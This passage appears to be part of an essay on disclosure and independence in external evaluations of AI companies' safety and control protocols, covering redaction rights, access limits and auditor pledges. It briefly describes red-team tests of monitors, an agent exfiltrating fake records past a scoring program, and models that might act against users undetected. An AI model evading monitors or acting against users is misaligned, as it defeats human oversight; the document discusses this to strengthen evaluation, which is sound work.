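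The law leaves much of this open. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay, and the voluntary code of practice that accompanies it sets deadlines in days. A 2025 draft of the code asked for the chain of events and a root cause analysis, but Ezell and colleagues pointed out at the time that the EU had not explained how to do that analysis or what information to base it on. Customers may never see reports sent to a regulator. In the United States, OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the wiki incident, so the public still depends on companies to volunteer information about many failures that hurt nobody.

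### What to withhold

A complete report could help an attacker. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping safety information private: some would be useful to malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The difference matters to readers because a company can usually describe an attack once it has blocked it, but may keep commercial information private for years and profits from doing so.

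Evaluators of a control protocol have good reason to withhold working instructions for attacks that nobody has fixed, seeded cases still in use, and customers' data. They also have good reason to withhold the test scenarios, because a future model could learn them from the open web and then recognise them.

The case for withholding the numbers in the form is weak. An attacker gains little from learning that the company ran 590 trials or that its scoring program missed 3 of 60 thefts. The company also doesn't need to hide that a weakness exists. It could report immediately that a red team got fake records out through an automatic channel to a supplier, and wait to name the channel until the weakness is fixed.

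Whether to publish the monitor's instructions is harder to decide. The company's claim already assumes that the agent has read them, so publishing them shouldn't change the miss rate if the test was sound. A company that is reluctant to publish them may doubt its own figure, or it may be thinking of human attackers, whom the claim doesn't cover. An outside evaluator who reads the instructions in private could tell which explanation is more likely.

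### Who decides what to withhold

A company knows best which of its information is secret, but it also has a reason to hide bad results. In 2026 several companies gave outsiders access, on terms that differed in how the company and the outsiders shared the decision about what to publish.

Some of METR's earlier agreements required it to submit public reports for approval, but its pilot with four companies early in the year did not. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. However, a company could leave the pilot without public notice until it approved the use of its private information. Suppose ten companies join such a project, three with weak protocols, and two of those three leave after seeing their private results. Readers will see one weak protocol among eight companies instead of three among ten, and they won't be able to tell that any companies left.

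The companies in the pilot could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The report is therefore unsuitable for ranking the four companies.

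In October, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions, but according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026), Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

Redactions can remove much of the important evidence even when the evaluator is free to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't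 discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing, which the pilot did not guarantee, but they still have to trust METR's judgement.

The right to redact did not prevent METR from disagreeing in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning. METR had read a private version of the company's report. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns the February edition, it saw five passages missing from the public text and received answers to more than two dozen questions. This is probably the best use of an outside evaluator when secrecy is unavoidable, because someone other than the company has checked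 the redacted material.

OpenAI's terms are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but reaches the same judgement about the pilot.

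*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff involved, who will have six weeks with a handful of models, and it will decide whether to grant each request for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce can say whether the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

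Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. This restriction would be especially damaging in a test of a control protocol, because a company's most capable agents may work inside it for months before customers can use them. The public could learn how well the safeguards handle an older model and nothing about how they handle the current one. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, which is a real check on OpenAI's managers but gives outsiders no way to compare companies.

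Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This helps keep employees' mistaken remarks out of the report, but it also allows OpenAI to keep out true remarks that are embarrassing. Apollo may still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

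Restricted access can limit a report more than redaction does. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect this. If so, the outcome is no evidence that the safeguards work, just as an indeterminate mock attack on a nuclear plant is no evidence that the plant's defence works.

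Money is another source of influence. Anthropic's criteria say that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Yet Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. An evaluator that refuses payment still isn't fully independent, because it needs the company's permission to return.

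A fairer arrangement would let the company propose redactions but leave the decision to someone with less at stake, such as a regulator or an independent board committee. The report should mark each redaction, give the reason for it and set a date for reviewing it. The company should not be able to redact the counts, the bounds or the fact that a weakness exists. If the company leaves the project, the evaluator should be free to say so.

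### The American auditor commitments

Anthropic and other developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 and pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic is working with METR, Accenture and SecureBio, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Mowshowitz says OpenAI presents its pilot with Transluce as meeting its commitments under the accord, and he finds this plausible. If so, the accord requires less than the employee-level access that Altman promised. OpenAI and Transluce plan a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

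A pledge to work with an auditor doesn't settle what the auditor may see or publish. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the conditions under which evaluators work, and Transluce will use it to document its pilot at OpenAI. Auditors hired under the accord would be wise to document their work with it too, and to settle their rights to publish before they start, while they can still turn the job down.
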